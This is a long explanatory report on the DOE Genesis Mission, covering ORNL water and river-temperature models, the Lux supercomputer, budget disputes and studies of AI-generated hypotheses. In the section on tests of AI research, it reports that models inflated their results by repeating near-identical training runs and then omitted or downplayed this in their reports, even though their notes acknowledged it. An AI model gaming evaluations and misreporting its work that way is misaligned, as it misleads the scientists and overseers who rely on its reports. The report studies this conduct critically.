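These are first-phase projects, meant to find out which ideas deserve more money. The grants last nine months and are worth $500,000 to $750,000 each, according to E3SM. Selection only begins negotiations, which the Department of Energy can still cancel, according to its August summary. The water projects were therefore at an early stage in December 2026, and most of the evidence on how well they might work comes from older models.

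### Rivers and the water under them

The partners in Lu's project, HydroORBIT, are Georgia Tech, AMD and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs dams, nuclear stations and other plants. The team wants to predict rivers and groundwater together because water moves between them. In a long dry spell, much of the water in a river may have seeped in from the ground, so a model that leaves out groundwater could predict too little flow. Heavy pumping from wells can instead draw water away from the river.

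The project's full title describes the model as "physics-informed", which usually means that its developers build a physical law into the network or penalise results that break one. For water, an obvious choice is the balance

change in storage = rain and snow − evaporation − outflow.

If 100 mm of rain falls on a river basin in a month, 60 mm evaporates and 30 mm leaves through the river, then the soil, lakes and aquifers must hold 10 mm more than before. If a neural network predicts an increase of 20 mm, this water balance shows that the prediction is 10 mm too high. It cannot show whether the 10 mm actually stored is in a reservoir, where an operator can use it, or deep underground.

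*Advancing Land Surface Modeling through Trustworthy AI* (Lu, 2025), a talk at a webinar on land models, describes a progression from physical models to networks that learn from observations, and then to foundation models. The middle stage often uses long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which retain information from earlier inputs. This is useful for modeling rivers because a storm raises a river more when the ground is already wet.

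LSTM networks already match traditional models in predicting daily streamflow, according to an opinion article in Eos, an Earth science magazine. The article urges caution because a single national model has to cover very different landscapes. Modeling snow-fed streams in Colorado requires different data than modeling drained fields in Iowa. A foundation model might learn what these landscapes have in common, but Lu's team will need to test it on river basins left out of the training data to find out.

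Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Real-time, AI-based water intelligence for U.S. energy systems* promotes the ORBIT weather networks for this work, but its accuracy figures come from weather and climate maps and do not measure how well the system predicts river conditions.

Argonne leads a similar project on surface water, groundwater and floods across the continental United States. Peng Chen of Georgia Tech (2026) is working with both laboratories, which may make it easier to compare the two models on the same rivers.

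### River temperature in the Tennessee Valley

More than 70% of US electricity comes from power stations that use water for cooling. They boil water into steam to drive a turbine, then cool the steam back into water. A nuclear station that generates 1,000 MW of electricity has to get rid of about 2,000 MW of heat, and many stations put some or all of it into a river.

If the heat mixes through the whole river, it warms the water by

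Δ*T* = *Q* / (4.2 × *F*),

where *Q* is the heat in megawatts, *F* is the flow in cubic metres a second, and 4.2 is the energy in megajoules that warms a cubic metre of water by 1 °C. With a flow of 500 cubic metres a second, the station warms the river by about 0.95 °C. If a drought halves the flow, the warming doubles to 1.9 °C.

Suppose the station's permit limits the river to 32 °C downstream. If the water arrives at 31 °C and flows at 500 cubic metres a second, the station reaches this limit at full power. If the water arrives at 31.5 °C at the same flow, the station has to cut its heat output to about half, unless it can release the rest into the air through cooling towers. Warmer water also cools the steam less effectively, so the turbine produces less electricity from the same fuel.

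Wang's project is meant to forecast water supply, streamflow and river temperature for the Tennessee Valley weeks to years ahead. Sean Turner of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that the region's nuclear stations need cool water from hydropower dams upstream. Operators who release too much water early in a heatwave may have too little left for the hottest days, but if they save it for heat that never comes, they may generate hydropower at a less useful time.

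Barber, Mejia and Greybush (2024), in *Integrating data-driven methods with a complex hydrodynamic modelling system*, studied this problem at TVA's Browns Ferry nuclear station. They pointed out that a poor temperature forecast can make a station cut its output unnecessarily, or leave operators too little time to prevent the river from getting too warm. They found that the range of workable dam schedules varied with the weather, so a better forecast could help operators choose a better schedule.

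ORNL already has a river-temperature model, RiTHyMs, which could serve as a starting point. It is an LSTM network trained on nine years of daily measurements from about 300 river gauges. ORNL's *AI model delivers river temperature insights, strengthening US energy security* gives its average error as 1.1 °C, about the same as that of conventional models that need more data. Its inputs are available for all 2.7 million stretches of river in the continental United States, so it can estimate temperatures where there are no sensors.

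RiTHyMs also stayed accurate in very hot weather, which is encouraging because hot spells, like grid failures, are a small part of the training data but matter most to operators. Still, an error of 1.1 °C is larger than the station's effect on the river in the example above. It would be good enough to compare possible sites for a power station, but an operator deciding whether to cut output tomorrow would want a smaller error.

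RiTHyMs is difficult to use in the Tennessee Valley. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) scientists published the method in the *Journal of Hydrology* in December 2025 for rivers without strong effects from dams or heated water immediately upstream. Water from the bottom of a deep reservoir can be cold even in midsummer, and a power station can warm the next stretch of river. Willard and Varadharajan (2024) found that deep-learning models made larger errors at sites affected by dams or deep groundwater than at those where the air controls the water temperature. ORNL researchers are now adapting RiTHyMs to the Tennessee Valley Authority's managed rivers, where they will probably need to include the dams' operating schedules.

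The temperature model requires weather data, so a forecast of next summer's river temperatures also includes any error in the weather or climate forecast it uses. Estimates for last summer can use weather records instead. Beyond about two weeks, weather and climate forecasts can usually give only probabilities, such as a 60% chance that July will be among the warmest third of Julys. Slow changes in soil moisture, groundwater and ocean temperature provide some guidance, which is one reason to model them together.

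The nine-month project is too short for Wang's team to check a one-year forecast against the outcome, but the team can run the system on past years, using only information available at the time, and compare the results with what happened. Forty years of records may include only about four Julys with enough heat and low enough flow to force a power station to cut its output. Testing many rivers would provide more evidence, but neighbouring rivers tend to have the same droughts, so ten in the Tennessee Valley would provide much less than ten times as much information.

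## The first Genesis supercomputer and the dispute over money, autumn 2026

Frontier, which trained ORBIT and analyses the plant laboratory's images, is older than the Genesis Mission. Lux is the first large computer the DOE has added for the programme. Half of its computing time goes to paying users, and by early December 2026 Congress had not settled a budget dispute that includes the money to run it.

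### Lux and Discovery

Lux has more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs, eight to a node. In October 2025, ORNL expected to install it in early 2026. It was still under construction in July 2026, when StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that funded projects should begin using it in October. On 16 November it entered the Top500 ranking in 14th place with 220.79 petaflops, according to OLCF. Frontier scored 1,353 petaflops, about six times as much, in the June ranking (TOP500, 2026).

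ORNL's next flagship supercomputer, Discovery, is due in 2028. HPE will build it with newer AMD processors, and ORNL expects it to outperform Frontier in every part of the system. Newspaper headlines that OLCF (2025) collected put the deal for both machines at $1 billion.

Lux's fourteenth place on the Top500 is a poor guide to its AI performance, because the test uses 64-bit numbers and AI can use shorter ones. Lux has a theoretical peak of 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which suit training neural networks, the peak is 20 exaflops, or 63 times as much. With 4-bit numbers, which can be enough to run a network after training, it is 40 exaflops.

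### Why AI can use less precise numbers

Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less time to move. Each of Lux's GPUs can read 8 terabytes a second from its memory, which is a trillion 64-bit numbers or 8 trillion 8-bit ones. For routines like AXPY, memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

Neural networks tolerate the rounding because each output is a sum of many products, so the rounding errors partly cancel, and because the answer seldom depends on the later digits. For example, a network that labels each pixel in a photograph as leaf or soil will choose leaf whether it puts the probability of leaf at 0.93 or 0.94.

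Simulations often add a tiny change to a large number, millions of times. Suppose the air in one cell of a climate model is at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and warms by 0.001 degrees at each time step. After 1,000 steps it should be at 301. One common 8-bit format can store only multiples of 32 in this range, so it would round 300 to 288. Adding 0.001 to 288 and rounding gives 288 again, so the air would never warm. With 64-bit numbers, the rounding error at each step is less than a trillionth of a degree.

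Training a network has a milder version of the same problem, because each step changes the parameters only slightly. Programmers usually avoid it by multiplying in a short number format while keeping the parameters and running totals in a longer one.

The gain from lower precision also depends on the type of chip. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* compared results on a mixed-precision test that resembles AI training. El Capitan, the DOE's fastest machine, scored 9.2 times as high on this test as on the standard one. LineShine, the Chinese machine that led the June ranking without any GPUs, scored only 3.6 times as high and came fourth.

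SCREAM and similar simulations are therefore still better run on Frontier, which is far faster at 64-bit arithmetic. Lux is better suited to networks and agents, partly because each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. A single Lux GPU could hold the parameters of the largest ORBIT network, which the team had to split across several GPUs on Frontier. Training that network would still require more than one GPU, because the computer must also store several other numbers for each parameter.

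Lux also shares Frontier's storage, so a team can run a simulation on Frontier and then use Lux to train a surrogate model on the output, without copying the data to another site. OLCF can set aside some of Lux's nodes for programs that run continuously. This would help the plant laboratory's agents, which sometimes have to wait in Frontier's queue.

### AMD's half of the machine

AMD leads the Lux project and is investing in it alongside the DOE. HPE builds the hardware, and the system uses Oracle's cloud technology. OLCF operates the machine for the DOE, as it does Frontier. The DOE described Lux as a new kind of partnership, and Discovery as part of a competitive procurement.

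Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80% of what 500 nodes could supply running nonstop. The remainder leaves some room for maintenance and for the programs that run all the time. Half of the 3.5 million goes to the Genesis Mission, and the other half is for paid use. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing, and offer some to new partners, which may be companies or public bodies.

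The paid half is for large customers. OLCF requires each of them to buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously. The paid half totals 875,000 node-hours over six months, so it can serve at most five customers at a time, and fewer after AMD takes its share.

Whether this is a good bargain for scientists depends on how much of the cost AMD pays. If AMD pays half, Genesis researchers get about as much computing as they would from a machine half the size bought by the DOE alone, and they can occasionally use the full machine. If AMD pays much less than half, the public is subsidising the company's test bed. Either way, ORNL's users have a practical advantage because Frontier, Lux and Discovery all have AMD GPUs, so a team that has already moved its program from CUDA to HIP should have much less rewriting to do.

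If the Genesis half were split equally among the programme's 297 projects, each would get

1,750,000 / 297 ≈ 5,900 node-hours a year.

An equal share of Lux, about 5,900 node-hours, would keep one node busy for eight months, or 500 nodes for about 12 hours. Actual allotments differ because some projects need more computing time than others. A project like ChatHPC, which trains small coding assistants in minutes, could hardly use that much. SCREAM needs about 156,000 node-hours on Frontier for each simulated year. Even if a Lux node did three times the work of a Frontier node, an equal share would cover only about six weeks of simulated weather. Some projects will also run on other DOE machines, which include Equinox and Solstice, two AI computers planned for Argonne.

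### From $320 million to $5 billion

The order that launched the Genesis Mission committed no money to it, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The first awards, made in December 2025, were worth over $320 million, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). They included $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for an Argonne-led group that builds AI models. Some of the awards came from competitions that the DOE had opened in 2024, before the programme existed.

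The department then invited proposals for about $294 million more. It received over 5,000 applications and announced on 22 July 2026 that it had chosen 278 (Dahlkamp, 2026, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*). The teams came from 342 institutions, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 of the 17 national laboratories (AIP, 2026, *The Week of July 27, 2026*). The largest award, about a fifth of the total funding, was $60 million over three years for work on AI and nuclear energy.

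In October the Department of Energy added 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six smaller first-phase awards. It gave the new total as 297 projects, although the previous 278 plus these 18 make 296. ORNL's nine first-phase grants are worth no more than $6.75 million together. The laboratory is important to the programme much more because of its computers and the cloud than because of the projects it leads.

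At the July event, Michael Kratsios announced a far larger figure, saying that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that this covers research awards and other funding from more than 15 agencies, as well as datasets and facilities. Much of it is therefore not money that a scientist could apply for.

Some of the parts are public, and they come to about $1.85 billion. The DOE put in over $250 million for the research awards. The Department of Defense said it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, and NASA's head estimated over $100 million across several years. Congress still had to agree on spending for 2027, the source of the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, which is the largest part.

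Companies' separate contributions stood at over $800 million in July and had reached $2.5 billion by November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). They consist of computing time, access to models, and tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill for use. Google, for example, promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. Credits are useful to a team whose agents query a large model all day. But their dollar value depends on the price the company sets, and they can't be used to pay a technician or repair a greenhouse camera.

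### What the White House asked for and what Congress did

The White House's request for the 2027 budget year, which began on 1 October 2026, would have cut most of the DOE's research and spent more on AI computers. In June, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) compared the request with the previous year's budget and the House bill. The figures are in millions of dollars, and the second and third lines are parts of the Office of Science.

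| Budget line | 2026 | Request for 2027 | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,400 | 7,139 | 8,525 |
| Basic Energy Sciences | 2,678 | 2,146 | 2,779 |
| Biological and Environmental Research | 854 | 396 | 800 |
| Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation | 3,033 | 1,122 | 1,850 |

The requested cut to the Office of Science is 15% by these figures. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the 2026 budget at $8.25 billion, and its figures give a cut of 13%.

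Climate research would have lost the most. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the White House said its plan "eliminates funding for climate change" research. The budget for Biological and Environmental Research, the division that pays for the DOE's climate work, would have shrunk by 54%. Its funding for Earth-system modelling, which includes E3SM, would have fallen by 76%, and the remaining work would have focused on AI and the Genesis Mission. The DOE would also have closed its Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility and ended most of its management of environmental data.

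Such cuts would also harm the AI models. ORBIT and ORBIT-2 learned from simulations and weather records. Without new measurements and better simulations, later models would have to learn from the same data, and scientists would have fewer ways to check the models' predictions about a warmer climate.

The request was more favourable to work on water and energy. It included $75 million for a joint programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) on water problems that threaten energy supplies, with another $100 million to come from the NSF. ORNL's river projects cover a similar subject. The difference in treatment may help explain why ORNL presents its soil project as research on critical minerals and does not mention climate.

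The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum to cover the operation of Lux, Equinox and Solstice, related building work, and quantum computing. The money was to come from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen hubs, which are regional projects to produce and use hydrogen, so it did not appear in the department's total.

The House bill rejected most of the research cuts. It would raise the Office of Science's budget slightly and cut Biological and Environmental Research by 6% instead of the proposed 54%, though that figure does not show how much of the division's money would go to climate research. The bill would cut applied energy research more deeply, taking 39% from the office for critical minerals and energy innovation. It would also end the budget lines for solar and wind research, which received $220 million and $100 million the year before, according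 to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*.

Wilkinson reported that both chambers turned down the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office. Neither opposed the Genesis Mission itself. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists support for it among the bill's aims. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft, released on 12 November, would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. That limit is well under half of what the White House wanted for the new office, though the two sums are not directly comparable because the request also covered quantum computing.

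None of this had become law by early December. The laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap due to expire at midnight on 11 December. If Congress continues to refuse money for running Lux, the DOE will have to pay for it another way, perhaps from its ordinary computing budget or from user fees.

### The argument over diverted money

Scientists worried about where the money for Genesis would come from almost as soon as the programme started. In an article on the DOE's reorganisation in late 2025, Cho reported fears that the new offices for AI and fusion would take parts of the Office of Science and leave it to shrink. One longtime observer of the department warned against abandoning the rest of science. In March 2026 the DOE announced it would merge its divisions for high-energy and nuclear physics, and some physicists expected their programmes to lose money to Genesis.

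Several critics support the programme but object to cuts to other research. At a hearing in December 2025, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, said she was enthusiastic about Genesis, but that the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants and fired excellent scientists, which would hurt the programme. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a former official in President Biden's White House, described Genesis as one part of federal research that cannot replace the work of agencies such as the NSF, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by 55%. Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the House panel for energy spending, objected to that panel's bill. She argued in House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican Energy and Water Development Funding Bill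 Increases Costs* that rising energy costs call for more energy research.

Darío Gil rejected the reports of diverted research funds in a November interview with Zhang. He told Wilkinson the same month that the programme needed more money from Congress to have the effect it should. "We are limited by funding," he said, adding that he did not like to complain about it. He called Congress indispensable to what he expects to be a ten-year effort. Gil had already said in June, in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that Congress needed to give more to research and development and pass a law to make the Genesis Mission permanent.

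Gil's request for more money does not by itself answer the complaint, because a programme can be short of funds and still take them from others. The best evidence is an account by IFP, a policy research group, of where the first $320 million and the money for the $294 million call came from. Most of it came from the DOE's regular annual budget, including money for work that the Office of Science already funded, or from money that the laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. A smaller part was new money from a July 2025 law, which gave the DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for AI at its nuclear weapons agency.

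If the yearly budget is fixed, spending on Genesis projects leaves less for other projects, though the work displaced may have been much the same. IFP also found that the DOE drew most of the 26 challenges from work the laboratories were already doing. ORNL loses no existing research if it uses Genesis money for a river model it would have built anyway. To the extent that this happened, critics overstate the harm to existing research, and supporters overstate how much new research the programme has paid for.

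The first $320 million in awards is also modest, at less than 4% of one year's budget for the Office of Science, and not all of it came from that office. A sum this small can still do harm if the loss falls on a few fields. Nuclear physics has a smaller budget than high-energy physics, so losing a few grants would affect a larger share of it.

The proposed cuts are better documented than any diversion of money that Congress had already approved. The White House asked to halve environmental research while spending $1.2 billion on AI and quantum computing, and Congress has so far refused most of the cut and most of the spending. The DOE could show what happened within the existing budget by publishing what each division spent on grants outside Genesis in 2025 and 2026, and marking which Genesis projects continue older ones. The Senate's limit of $467.8 million would also help by capping what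 the department could spend on the programme from the three offices the limit covers.

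## What tests show about AI-made hypotheses, 2025 to 2026

The argument about money depends partly on whether AI can help researchers think of explanations and test them, which is one of the hardest parts of research. ORNL has little evidence of its own, and its best documented case is a 40-day plant trial. Work in protein laboratories, a search of virus DNA and several tests on AI research are more informative, although these fields differ from most of the fields in which ORNL leads Genesis projects.

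People who say that AI made a discovery can mean several things, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

- **Is the hypothesis new?** A search of published papers can show that a hypothesis is old. It cannot show that it is new, because other scientists may know about it and not have published it yet.
- **Is it plausible?** Specialists can rate it before anyone tests it, preferably without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote it.
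- **Does it survive a test?** This takes an experiment that could have gone the other way, and a count of all the hypotheses tested, including the failures.
- **Did AI speed up the discovery?** The only good evidence is a comparison with similar scientists who worked on the same problem without the AI system.

Plausibility takes the least work to assess, but specialists disagree about it a lot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by AI. At first, the ratings predicted other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The company then had the raters discuss their scores and kept the comparisons the raters felt sure about. It estimates that researchers would agree with the resulting 92 comparisons 77% of the time. The best AI model in the study agreed with 60% of them. A few experts'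 opinion that a hypothesis is promising is therefore weak evidence, even when the experts are good.

### Protein designs in the laboratory

Protein design offers a clear laboratory test of AI-made hypotheses. A binder is a small protein made to bind tightly to a target molecule, as many drugs do. Each binder design is a hypothesis that a particular protein will bind to a particular target, and a laboratory can test it by making the protein and measuring how well it binds.

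Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets, with little human help after the first prompt. Over 20% of the designs worked, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the designs, and Anthropic puts the usual success rate in the field at 10 to 15%.

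If each design succeeds with probability *h*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of getting a binder, a laboratory needs to test 29 designs when the hit rate *h* is 10%, but only 14 when it is 20%. Testing fewer designs saves money on materials, but it saves less time, because the physical tests take weeks either way and a laboratory can run many together. The average hit rate also doesn't show the targets on which every design failed, where making more designs of the same kind might not help.

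The comparison with the usual rate is rough because that rate does not come from human teams working on the same 15 targets with the same budget. Most of the targets were standard ones that other groups had studied extensively, which let Anthropic compare its results with published ones but also gave Claude more earlier work to draw on. The two targets Anthropic describes as novel are a better test of what the models can do without that earlier work.

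Adaptyv Bio, one of the firms that tested the designs, judged Claude at least as good as an expert at running protein-design software, which is hard to set up and use, but noted that this is a long way from curing diseases. The campaign is good evidence that AI can produce hypotheses that pass a test. But people chose the targets, and a protein that binds to its target can still fail as a drug.

### The disputed enzyme system

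In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a finding closer to open-ended science. Claude agents had searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. The system they found has repeats like those of CRISPR, which scientists first noticed as an odd pattern in bacterial DNA and now use for gene editing.

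AI agents surveyed 1.9 billion protein clusters, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One was a family of enzymes in jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features specified in advance, so they can miss a pattern nobody thought to include. The session records show that Claude noticed the repeats when it examined the DNA directly.

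Laboratory work then showed that the virus makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats while it infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but nobody has yet shown what they do or that the enzyme is active. Claude found an unusual pattern and a reason to investigate it, which is an early stage in the hypothesis cycle.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding matched his team's unpublished work, The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The fullest account is *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had also shared unpublished information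 with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

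The system may be new to the published record but already familiar to specialists, so both sides can be right about its novelty. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew of such systems. A pattern missing from the literature is still useful to a scientist deciding what to work on next, but the fact that people had already seen this one seriously weakens it as evidence that AI sees things people miss. The objection also makes the hypothesis more plausible, since a team of specialists had independently thought the same enzymes worth four years of study.

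Credit is harder to settle. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but its technical report describes a later phase in which they directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The session records can show what prompted Claude to flag the repeats, but not whether something in its training made it more likely to do so. An outside audit of the training data could answer that, and dated files from Copenhagen could establish who saw the repeats first.

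The AI search took 21.5 hours, but comparing that with Mestre's four years would be misleading unless both teams had reached the same point. A fair figure for the AI side would also include the weeks of laboratory work and the time experts spent on the other candidates.

### Tests on AI research

The most detailed comparisons of AI with human researchers concern AI research, which is convenient to study because the experiments run entirely on computers. A model that does well in AI research may still do badly in a field where experiments are slow and data is scarce.

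*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slower training Sol's method caused and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

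Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If such runs vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Both models wrote in their working notes that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only briefly and Sol's omitted them, so either report would have misled a scientist who relied on it.

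Epoch measured the models against a human idea that had already succeeded, which is a demanding standard. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have fallen short too. But two newer models also fell short, even though they had probably learned about the human method in training, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading AI conference. They gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

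The agents' ideas were better than their experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, and that reviewers found these impressive. The agents then abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their papers and carried on. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. Judged on their proposals alone, the agents would have looked much better than they did in the finished papers.

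The sample was tiny. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular view in the debate over AI progress, which could have influenced the study. When they and their colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

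The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared models with 24 experts on eight AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. Experts and models proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. A model had a multiplier of 2 if it took 20 hours to reach a score that the best expert on that problem needed all 40 hours to reach.

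Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The comparison if anything favored the experts, because it set the model's average over six attempts against the best expert on each problem.

The problems also suited AI because a program could calculate each one's score in minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, one of the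 strongest models, rarely checked for this variation.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of the AI submissions adjusted a known method or combined several, while 72% of the human submissions combined published parts. The problems evidently rewarded skilful use of existing ideas, which is also how a lot of ordinary science advances.

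Differences between the models explain part of the gap between these studies. Opus 4.8, which failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, scored only 0.84 on *TasteVal*, so a newer model might have written better papers. The tasks probably matter more, because an agent with a reliable score can check whether each attempt helped, while one with an open question also has to decide what would count as an answer.

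Newer models still have that difficulty. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models in November on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from how the agents had set up the study. AI reviewers are a weak substitute for experts, but their judgments are consistent with the other results.

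### Why mathematics is easier to check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check it. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. An AI system can therefore produce thousands of wrong proofs with little harm, because the checker rejects them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem is new or interesting.

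An experiment can miss true hypotheses and support false ones. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory tests them all with an experiment that detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly supports 5% of the false ones. The experiment will support 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half of the supported hypotheses will be true. A second, independent test of those 88 with the same error rates would leave 32 true ones and two or three false ones, so about 93% would be true.

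The second round makes the results much more reliable, but it takes another set of experiments. If an AI system doubles the number of hypotheses without raising the share that are true, the laboratory has twice as many experiments to run and the same proportion of false leads. Ranking the hypotheses better would help more than generating them faster.

### Measuring a doubling

The Genesis Mission aims to double research productivity, but there is still no agreed unit for measuring it. Nextgov reported that Darío Gil said the programme could be judged by its scientific AI models and by advances in national security and economic development. None of these measures productivity, which is output per unit of input.

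Research productivity can be simple to calculate within a single field. If raising an alloy's working temperature by 10 °C once took $20 million of research and now takes $10 million, productivity has doubled. But measuring AI's effect also requires estimating what would have happened without it. Scientists tend to make the easy improvements first, so productivity might have fallen by half without AI, in which case holding it steady would be a large gain.

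The national figure would be even harder to interpret. Gil's target covers about $1 trillion of research a year, while the DOE's Office of Science spends $8.4 billion. Doubling the productivity of everything the office funds would raise national output by less than 1% if nothing else changed. If national output doubled, much of the cause could be companies that had adopted AI on their own.

IFP recommends that the DOE focus on fewer than 26 challenges and set measurable outcomes for them. The nuclear challenge already has two: developing reactors twice as fast and cutting operating costs by more than half. Such targets are much easier to check, but they don't isolate the effect of AI, because a parts shortage could hide a real gain and a change in licensing rules could be mistaken for one.

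### A fair comparison

The projects the DOE funded in July 2026 could provide better evidence. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, each team must rigorously evaluate whether its combination of AI and scientific work speeds up discovery, improves predictions or produces new insights. The laboratory's announcement does not describe a comparison group, which a team would need to show that AI made its work faster.

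A fair comparison could work like this:

1. The organisers choose narrow questions that a laboratory can answer within weeks, such as why one heat treatment makes a fusion alloy more likely to crack.
2. They pair teams of similar experience and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the AI agents. The teams swap for a later question, so that a difference in skill does not look like an effect of AI.
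3. Both teams get the same budget for salaries, machine time, AI use and experiments.
4. Before any test, each team registers its hypotheses, the results it predicts and how confident it is.
5. An editor rewrites all the hypotheses in one format. Specialists then rate their novelty and plausibility without knowing where they came from.
6. A separate laboratory runs the tests, also without knowing, and the organisers publish every result.

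Equal budgets would matter because, at the prices in *TasteVal*, one expert's attempt costs as much as about 32 attempts by the model. The AI team should be free to spend its money on many attempts, but its budget should also cover the time people spend sorting good attempts from bad.

Registration would stop a team from repeating an experiment until it gets a flattering result, as the models did in Epoch's test. It would also expose overconfidence. One standard penalty is (*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the probability the team gave and *r* is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if not. If a prediction failed, a team that was 90% sure of it would get a penalty of 0.81, and a team that was 60% sure would get 0.36. Because a team could get a low penalty by predicting the obvious, the specialists' ratings of novelty would have to count too.

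The comparison team should probably have some AI too. Scientists can already use commercial models, so comparing the Genesis agents with scientists who have no AI would exaggerate what the programme adds. Adding a third group without AI would show the effect of AI as a whole, but would make the study 50% larger.

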